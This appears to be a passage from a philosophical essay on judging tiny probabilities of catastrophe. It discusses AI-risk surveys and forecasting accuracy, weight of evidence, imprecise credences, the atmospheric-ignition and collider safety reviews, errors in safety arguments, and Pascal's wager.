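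The wording of a question affects the dates experts predict. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes a survey that the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 among people who had published at leading AI venues. Their median date for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. Their median date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. The two questions differ in their details, but hardly enough to justify a 56-year gap.

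### Forecasts that have come due

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, all on short-range matters such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. AI systems reached it that month. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

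By Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by almost 4 to 1. All four results together would favour it by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but each depends on how fast AI was improving in general, so the real figure is a good deal lower. The results are evidence about the speed of AI progress, so they support the experts' higher estimates of danger only if faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

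Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the experts' forecasts were further from the actual price. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicts no change. The institute points out that the rule did well because many of the questions were about improbable events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. Such a rule is no use for forecasting extinction, because it would be correct every year until extinction happened.

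Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. This works only if people's errors partly cancel out, so it doesn't correct for a scale that pushes everyone's answer in the same direction.

The institute had hoped to use forecasters' short-run accuracy to learn whose long-range judgement to trust. It found no significant correlation between accuracy on short-run questions, such as hydrogen prices and test scores, and estimates of any long-term risk, including extinction. The next large set of questions comes due in 2030.

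### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. This is somewhat reassuring, because if the experts had all been sure of conflicting answers, all of the variation would have come from disagreement.

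The newest estimates of catastrophe, from May and June 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It reports the median expert's probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the figures are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, they rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. In this faster scenario, the median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%, which is lower than the 20% that experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave without any assumption about AI. The world has hardly become safer since then, so the difference probably arises because the tournament's experts were recruited for studying extinction and the 2026 experts for studying AI.

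Superforecasters no longer always give lower probabilities of harm from AI than experts do. Their median probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 is 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also shows superforecasters and experts moving closer on how much AI will change society by 2040. On a scale where electricity ranks as 8 and the rise of humans as 10, the gap between their average forecasts fell from 0.36 points to 0.17 in nine months, mostly because superforecasters raised theirs. Events over those months seem to have brought the groups closer together, which four months of debate did not do, though this question was about AI's importance and not its danger.

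Other surveys give higher numbers. In the AI Impacts survey, the median probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. A year earlier the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median probably doubled while the mean barely moved because people like round numbers, so the median jumps straight from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them say 10% or more. Only a tenth of the people invited had replied, and the survey probably missed many researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. An audience can give very different answers from such a sample. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 people at a Harvard event on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* how likely a similar outcome was if AI development went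 on unimpeded. Their median answer after the event was 70%.

The word "catastrophic" also means very different things in different surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual, but a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count. The forecasting panel used the same financial threshold and a much lower threshold for deaths, and its experts put the chance of such an event by 2031 at no more than one in four. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 85%. The risks overlap, and some, such as growing inequality, aren't single events, so the two surveys don't strictly contradict each other. Still, people who judge 24 risks one at a time are likely to overstate the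 total, for the same reason that unpacking an event makes it seem more probable.

Readers can easily misunderstand what a number refers to, even with the source in front of them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its summary changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. The forecasting institute also made a mistake when it first reported its panellists' answers as the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, because it had asked them what share of the panel would eventually say that each best described what had happened. It corrected this after readers of its *Introducing LEAP*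 objected.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not act on such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. It could get a probability by counting similar past cases, by calculating it from a sound model, or by asking people for their judgement. They say there are no similar past cases of extinction by AI and no adequate model of it, which leaves only judgement, and nobody can check how good that judgement is.

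They are right about the reference class, as the conflicting figures from extinct mammals and failed prophets showed. A loose comparison can still cast doubt on an extreme estimate, as the comparison with mammals does for 1 in 15 million, but it is too imprecise to settle whether the probability is 1% or 10%.

The second step also holds for AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact because they understand orbits and can count asteroids. Nobody has a tested theory of which goals AI systems acquire, or of what governments would do if an AI system got out of control. Carlsmith's chain of six premises has the form of a model, but every number in it is his own judgement. This objection would be weaker against other speculative catastrophes. When physicists assessed the risk from colliders, they had a well-tested theory and a natural experiment, cosmic rays.

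Most of the dispute is about the third step. A forecaster's record is very weak evidence of how well they judge tiny probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.01%. If none of them happens, that outcome was only 2.7 times as likely under the second forecaster's probabilities as under the first's. Reaching a ratio of 100 would take more than 450 such questions, and researchers don't have 450 independent potential catastrophes with known outcomes.

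Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they become like religious ones. A single outcome can't refute any probability strictly between 0 and 1, including a forecast of a 10% chance of rain, so this standard is too strict for the number itself. It makes more sense for the beliefs behind the number. Someone who expects AI to escape human control should be able to say what they would expect to see first. But the tournament's most and least worried participants made largely similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes will do little to show which group is right.

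So Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case that the estimates are unreliable. But low estimates are as unreliable as high ones, because someone who calls the danger negligible has no better reference class, model or track record. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% within a decade does not seem unreasonable.

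It also doesn't follow that governments can do without a number. As Chappell says, refusing to give one amounts in practice to treating the probability as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor might object that they do recommend action. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, such as making society more resilient to attacks of all kinds. But someone certain that AI could never cause extinction would choose the same policies. A measure that has serious drawbacks, and whose only benefit is to make extinction less likely, always fails their test. Chappell is right about those measures, which are the ones people argue about.

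Their point about legitimacy still holds. A charity may spend its donors' money on one person's hunch, while a government that closes a laboratory has to justify itself to people who don't share the hunch. This gives governments a reason to demand better evidence before they use coercion, but not a reason to think the risk is small.

### Weight of evidence

Two probabilities can be equal and still deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose exactly one ball in a thousand is marked in one urn. A second urn probably has no marked balls, but there is a 1% chance that a tenth of its balls are marked. The chance of drawing a marked ball is 1 in 1,000 for both urns. If someone draws fifty balls from each, putting each ball back, and none is marked, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000 for the first urn but falls to about 1 in 190,000 for the second. A single marked ball from the second urn would have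 raised its chance to 1 in 10.

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. Franklin explains in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* that when a probability has low weight, a little more evidence is likely to change it drastically. Nearly all probability estimates for speculative catastrophes have low weight.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued against relying on estimates of very low probabilities in a 2012 blog post. *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes his definition of a Pascal's scam as a movement or belief system that asks people to hope for or worry about something very improbable because the stakes would be so high. Szabo thinks the reasoning that makes a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a billion dollars worth nearly a million dollars of effort fails outside lotteries, because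 in real life a low probability almost always comes from poor evidence rather than known odds. *Probability* (2013), which reprints more of the post, includes his claim that there is then usually no feasible way to tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one in a billion.

The survey of college graduates supports his claim, since the same people gave answers almost a million times apart. A difference that large greatly changes the estimated benefit of reducing a risk. Suppose a programme would halve the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people. The programme saves four million lives in expectation if that chance is 1 in 1,000, but only four lives if it is 1 in a billion.

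But being unable to tell the two figures apart doesn't justify using the lower one. Someone who thinks each is equally likely to be right should have an overall credence of about 1 in 2,000, because the higher figure contributes almost everything to the average. To get anywhere near one in a billion, they would have to be almost certain that the higher figure is wrong, and poor evidence rarely justifies that much certainty. The dispute over the burden of proof is about whether they may start out that certain.

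Szabo also infers that new evidence is as likely to divide the probability by some factor X as to multiply it by X, and that X is larger when the original evidence is poorer. This can't be true of a coherent credence. By the laws of probability, a credence in a hypothesis H must equal the average of the credences the person might have after learning whether E is true, weighted by how likely each result is:

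Pr(H) = Pr(E) × Pr(H | E) + Pr(not E) × Pr(H | not E)

Taken literally, Szabo's symmetric case, in which a credence is equally likely to be multiplied or divided by X, would be an argument for worrying more. If X is 10, a credence of 1 in 1,000 is equally likely to become 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Its expected future value is then about 1 in 200, five times its current value, and anyone who expected this should raise their credence today. The same is true for every X above 1, because the average of X and 1/X is then more than 1.

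If an estimate can only rise by a factor of X or fall by the same factor, the chance of a rise must be 1 in X + 1 for the average later estimate to equal the current one. A tenfold rise then has a probability of 1 in 11 and a tenfold fall 10 in 11. So small probabilities usually fall when evidence comes in, as the second urn's would. Szabo also says that a fall is more likely, but he attributes this to human imagination and bias. A fall would be more likely even for a perfectly unbiased person, who would still have no reason to lower the estimate in advance, because the rare large rise makes up for all the falls.

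Szabo may have been thinking of the estimates people actually hold, which needn't be coherent. Estimates inflated by vivid stories and easily recalled examples will tend to fall as evidence comes in. People who believe their own estimate is inflated in this way should lower it now, by as much as they expect it to fall on average. The size of that correction is an empirical question, and Szabo offers no data on it.

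Franklin draws a different practical lesson from the same idea. If a probability has little weight, much is at stake and further evidence is easy to get, it is sensible to look for that evidence. He quotes Pascal's example of an heir who finds the deeds to his house and would not neglect to examine them just because they may be false. This is better advice than Szabo's where it applies. A few physicists could check the safety of a collider for a tiny fraction of what the machine cost. But for some catastrophes the only evidence that is easy to get is more opinions, and in the tournament even four months of those changed hardly anybody's mind.

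### A range in place of a number

If we can't tell from the evidence whether a catastrophe's probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, perhaps nobody should pick a single number. Many philosophers think a rational person's credence can be imprecise, meaning that a range represents it better than a point. More exactly, the person has a set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence, and the range runs from the lowest probability to the highest that these functions assign.

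Adam Elga argues against this in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next thing to be toothpaste? It seems silly to say 41.7%, and a range such as 10% to 80% looks more honest. Elga thinks it leads to bad decisions. He considers two bets on some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

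- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

A person who accepts both bets gains $5 whether or not it rains, so nobody who cares about money should turn down both. Bet A is favourable if the probability of rain is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. Someone who puts the probability of rain anywhere from 10% to 80% can't say that either bet is favourable. If that makes it reasonable to decline each bet, they may decline both and miss a certain $5. They could avoid this by always using the middle of the range, 45%, but then they would be acting as if they had a precise credence, which they said the evidence couldn't justify.

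Elga argues that declining A doesn't oblige them to accept B. If someone who cares only about money has declined A, her beliefs and possible gains and losses when she considers B are the same as if she had never been offered A. Declining B therefore can't be irrational in one case but not in the other.

One reply is to put the constraint on the first choice instead of the second. Someone who knows that B is coming, but can't be sure of accepting it, has a good reason to accept A, because that rules out ending up with neither. This reason doesn't exist when A is offered alone, so the two situations are different. The reply works for Elga's bets, but it requires people to know what offers are coming, which they rarely do. The alternative is also unattractive, because a precise credence about the stranger's bag would often be the first number that occurred to someone, and the graduates' answers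 show how much that number can depend on the form they are filling in.

Even if imprecise credences are rational, they don't always determine what to do. Suppose the money for the programme that halves the risk of losing eight billion lives could instead save a thousand people for certain. The programme saves more lives in expectation only if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1 in 4 million. A range from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000 falls on both sides of that threshold, so it doesn't settle which option is better. If the money could otherwise save only two people, the programme would save more lives in expectation at every probability in the range. People can therefore agree on cheap precautions without agreeing on a probability, but for expensive ones they need either more evidence or a rule for which end of the range to act on.

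## When the calculation that shows safety may be wrong

For some speculative catastrophes, the evidence goes well beyond opinion. Physicists have calculated whether a nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere and whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Both scenarios are vivid and unprecedented, and the evidence against both is strong and specific. It is harder to decide how far to trust a calculated risk of one in a billion when the people who calculated it may have made a mistake.

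### Setting fire to the atmosphere

The worry grew out of the same idea as the hydrogen bomb. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested in 1941 that a fission explosion could ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which led Edward Teller to begin his long effort to build a hydrogen bomb. If a bomb could make deuterium fuse, perhaps it could also make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Fusion in one patch of air might then ignite the next, until it had spread through the whole atmosphere.

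Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks the ignition of the atmosphere by a nuclear bomb was the first man-made catastrophe of its kind that scientists seriously considered. He credits a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller with more or less refuting the possibility. The report dates from 1946, the year after the first bombs exploded. A forum user, undefined314, quotes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the Manhattan Project, recalled that Teller had given the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos and that Konopinski's work settled the question.

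The fire can spread only if hot air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The fusing nuclei share their energy with electrons, which radiate much of it away, and air is too transparent to trap the radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that they react every time they collide. Even with that assumption, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

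The safety margin became thin at around a hundred billion degrees. But to start a fire at that temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius. That would take over a thousand tonnes of fissile material even if the bomb were perfectly efficient, and at most about 1% of a real bomb's energy would be available to heat the air. A hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous, because it wastes less of its energy as radiation. In a fireball that large, however, radiation passing through would draw more energy from the electrons, which would put the fire out.

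Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

They gave no figure for the risk, but one appeared later. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Compton said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this number. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

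The figure still shows how much risk Compton would accept. More than two billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million had an expected toll of over 6,000 deaths. Kent notes that the interview seems to have caused no controversy.

### The evidence from cosmic rays

Besides black holes and strangelets, the physicists who reviewed RHIC's safety had to consider a collapse of the vacuum. Physicists think the vacuum can exist in different states, and ours may not be the one with the lowest energy. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance could start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

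In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe and his colleagues quickly dismissed black holes, because even on extremely generous assumptions, gravity in the collisions would reach only 10^−22 of the strength needed to form one. They spent longer on strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. Strangelets would be dangerous only if strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, collisions can produce such lumps, and the lumps have a negative charge. The reviewers thought each of these four conditions unlikely.

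They could also check the theory against cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei like those in the collider. Over the Moon's lifetime, iron nuclei have hit iron on its surface about 10^28 times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and about 2 × 10^22 times at the equivalent of RHIC's energy. RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

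But a cosmic ray strikes the Moon from one side, so any strangelet it creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light and would probably break up when it hit other nuclei. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The Moon might therefore have survived collisions that would be catastrophic in a laboratory.

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* addresses this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some collide nearly head-on, and any slow strangelets they made would drift until a new star swept them up. The strangelets would then consume the star, and the event would look much like a supernova. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz calculated that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth over ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

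This argument also has a loophole, because a strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but decayed long before a star could form, might be deadly in a laboratory and harmless in space. The Brookhaven reviewers thought this scenario highly contrived, but admitted that someone who insists on the worst assumption at every point can get around any limit based purely on observation.

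Their best reply was that escaping a limit doesn't make a disaster more likely, and the theoretical reasons to doubt all four conditions still apply.

The physicists were less careful when they described how strong their limits were. Dar and his colleagues said it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent points out that this doesn't follow. If the risk were as high as their limit allows, a run of that length would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

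Kent later guessed how that happened. On the reviewers' most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^−10,000, effectively zero. But if RHIC had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is little evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk. After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed the reassuring words and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

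### Correcting for survival

The cosmic-ray argument has another gap when applied to vacuum decay, because no one could survive to observe the decay. A bubble of decayed vacuum expanding at the speed of light would kill observers before they could see it coming, so anyone who looks will find their surroundings intact however often such bubbles form. This weakens the evidence from the roughly 10^47 comparable collisions that have occurred close enough for their effects to have reached us, none of which has destroyed the vacuum here.

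In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed as evidence, because that date doesn't depend on our having survived. If catastrophes strike any given region of space once every τ years on average, the probability that a region is still intact at time t after the Big Bang is e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, few regions last long, so most observers should live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet. If τ were less than 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed so late.

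They concluded that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. According to the Brookhaven review, nature would trigger these catastrophes at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, so they put the risk from accelerators below 10^−12 a year.

Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that the Earth's date of formation is usually no evidence about such risks. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. If the danger is constant from then on, a planet that formed early is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed late. This seems right for strangelets, but not for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets yet. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes and rely on the date mainly for vacuum decay.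 For the other dangers, they point out that the neighbouring planets and many very old stars still exist.

Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand. He says the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review give a factor of only ten, which would make the limit 10^−10 a year. If Thomas is right that long survival is evidence even against dangers nobody could survive, the gap was already smaller than Tegmark and Bostrom thought.

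### The risk that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed and repaired this gap. They draw a general lesson from it. When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, that is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The probability we want is

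P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

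Making the report's own figure smaller therefore has almost no effect on the total in the formula. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), mentioned probabilities below 10^−40. If he had said 10^−20 instead, the total would be practically the same.

Ord and his colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. First, the underlying theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity. Second, the model may leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The yield was 15 megatons, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Third,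 someone may miscalculate. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

Such mistakes are common. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake. The supernova argument about strangelets has around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. That is more than 100,000 times the argument's upper limit on the risk.

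Uncertainty about an argument can raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on the risk the argument gives. Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is one in a billion, uncertainty should raise the estimate, because almost any other figure would be higher. If the calculated risk were 99.9%, the same uncertainty would lower the estimate.

The formula follows from the laws of probability, so only the numbers that go into it are open to dispute. The chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument matters most, and Ord and his colleagues admit we have very little idea what it is. In the example above, changing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would lower the total from 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion.

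The two guesses also depend on what counts as a flaw. Many published errors are slips in rounding or copying that don't change the conclusion. If these count, flaws are common, but a flawed argument is hardly more worrying than a sound one. If only errors that invalidate the case for safety count, a flaw is more worrying, but the error rates from hospitals and journals overstate how common such flaws are. Combining the high error rate from the first definition with the high risk from the second exaggerates the danger. The RHIC gap didn't change the conclusion, since Tegmark and Bostrom still found the risk tiny after correcting for it.

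Ord and his colleagues apply their method to the LHC by supposing, for illustration, that up to 1,000 expected deaths would be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total chance of a disaster that kills everyone must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and conclude that the collider's safety report should not be the final assessment of its safety.

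But a figure above 0.15% needs an argument just as much. Thorstad and Chappell's dispute over who has to justify a probability raises the same issue. An error in the supernova calculation would not make strange matter stable, give it a negative charge or let gold nuclei produce it. Someone who thinks all four conditions for a dangerous strangelet are unlikely could reasonably put the remaining risk well below 0.15%, unless the error also undermined the reasons for doubting those conditions.

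Critics have objected that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and his colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel out. This is a good answer, but it shows how much the method depends on judging mechanisms. We have to learn from the physics, not the formula, whether a collider is more like a pencil or more like Castle Bravo.

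They also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take the report's one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million. The average is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

### Independent arguments

A second argument for safety helps most when it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is 1 in 1,000, the risk from error falls to one in a billion. But if a flaw in the first argument makes a flaw in the second 10% likely, the risk is one in ten million. Two safety arguments that rely on the same physics can fail together, as the cooling systems at Browns Ferry did because their cables ran together.

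Ord and his colleagues praise a 2008 paper on black holes at the LHC by Mangano and Steven Giddings for backing up each argument with another in case it fails. Earlier physicists had mostly assumed that any black hole would evaporate at once. Giddings and Mangano first argue that several different theories predict this. If those theories are wrong, and cosmic rays have been making lasting black holes without harm, the collider's could still be dangerous, but only if black holes quickly lose their electric charge. That is unlikely if they can't even evaporate. If they do lose it, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth will naturally last, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* reached much the same conclusion about stable black holes.

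The layers are not fully independent, since all of them use theories of gravity. Kent likewise warns that the cosmic-ray limits on the risk from strangelets rest on theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory might undermine both those limits and the theoretical arguments. Still, physicists would have to be wrong in several different ways at once for a black hole to destroy the Earth, which is a much better reason for confidence than a single calculation that gives a very small probability.

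### How small a risk is acceptable

Kent thought the physicists had never seriously asked how improbable a catastrophe has to be before an experiment should go ahead. With six billion people alive, the strangelet limit of 2 in 100 million meant up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious Brookhaven limit, 1 in 100,000, meant up to 60,000. He doubted that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

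The multiplication gives an expected value, and de Rújula would need some reason to reject it. The figure of 120 deaths is an upper bound, not a forecast, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero. He argues that if a risk as high as the bound would be unacceptable, the bound alone can't show that the experiment is safe. The Brookhaven reviewers could answer that they had never needed the bound, because they thought the theoretical arguments were sufficient on their own. Kent called this position possibly defensible, but said it was not the one they had first presented to the public.

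To find an acceptable level of risk, he looked at British rules for nuclear waste disposal, which require further precautions until the risk of an accident that might kill about five people is below one in a million a year. If the harm of an accident is proportional to the number of deaths, the equivalent limit for one that kills everyone is about 10^−15 a year. Counting the 10^17 people who might live over the next billion years would lower the limit to 10^−22.

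Some people at Brookhaven and CERN considered a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". Under this test, a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which is perhaps one in a billion in any given year. Kent replies that one danger doesn't excuse adding another. Nobody would forgive an industry for killing 10,000 people a year just because far more die of natural causes.

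Kent's objection is convincing, but his standard is probably impossible to meet. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 10^−12 a year to satisfy the looser of his two limits. Nobody could defend a judgement that precise about what happens when the physics is wrong. Kent also concedes that research might lead to discoveries that save a great many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10^−15. When the risks are that small, an experiment's possible benefits matter as much as its possible harms, so a limit on the harm alone can't settle whether to go ahead.

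Kent's proposals about procedure are easier to follow. He wanted institutions to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone assesses a particular experiment, to start studying the risks well in advance, and to involve experts with no stake in the result. Ord and his colleagues would add a "red team" to argue that the experiment is dangerous. In RHIC's case, Kent understood that the government had given its approval partly because of the first Brookhaven review, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the reviewers withdrew their reassurances about the limits.

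## Pascal's wager, rival hypotheses and the precautionary principle

Kent's limit on acceptable risk became ten million times stricter when he counted everyone who might live over the next billion years. If the possible loss were infinite, no risk above zero would be acceptable. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal used an infinite stake in a similar way to argue for a religious life. Some arguments for precaution against catastrophe have the same structure and some of the same problems.

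### The decision table

Pascal's wager is the argument that any positive chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite cost. Pascal thought that reason couldn't settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to live one way or the other and should pick the better bet. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, takes "wagering for God" to mean adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death.

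The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out the argument in three premises:

1. The payoffs are those in the table below, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers.
2. A rational person gives God's existence a positive probability, p.
3. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value, if there is one.

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) | Expected value |
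|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | finite |

The expected value of wagering for God is p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁, where p is the probability that God exists and f₁ is the finite payoff of wagering for God if he doesn't. This is infinite for any p above zero, however small. Wagering against God has a finite expected value, so Pascal concludes that a rational person wagers for God.

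Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that the infinite payoff in the first premise doesn't fit standard decision theory. That theory assumes that someone who prefers salvation to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing, will regard some chance of salvation as worth exactly a dollar. If salvation is infinitely valuable, no such chance exists, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance is worth far more than a dollar and a zero chance is worth nothing. Other critics accept infinite payoffs but argue that the table should include more of them, since a forgiving God might reward everybody.

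A strict atheist rejects the second premise and sets p at zero, which removes the infinite term. Someone who thinks the idea of God is contradictory can do this consistently, but anyone else would be certain that something logically possible is false. Another option is to assign no probability to God's existence, not even zero. Pascal's own remark that reason can decide nothing here gives this option some support.

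The usual counterexample to the third premise is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The game has infinite expected value, but hardly anyone would give up everything they own to play it once.

### Mixed strategies

Hájek, developing a point made by Antony Duff, argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as wagering for God outright. The same is true of wagering for God only if a particular lottery ticket wins, and even of going for a beer, since the drinker might end up religious anyway. If every action has infinite expected value, the third premise gives no reason to prefer one to another. Pascal used an infinite reward so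 that his argument would work however small the probability of God's existence, but the expected value is then also infinite however small the chance that a given action leads to God.

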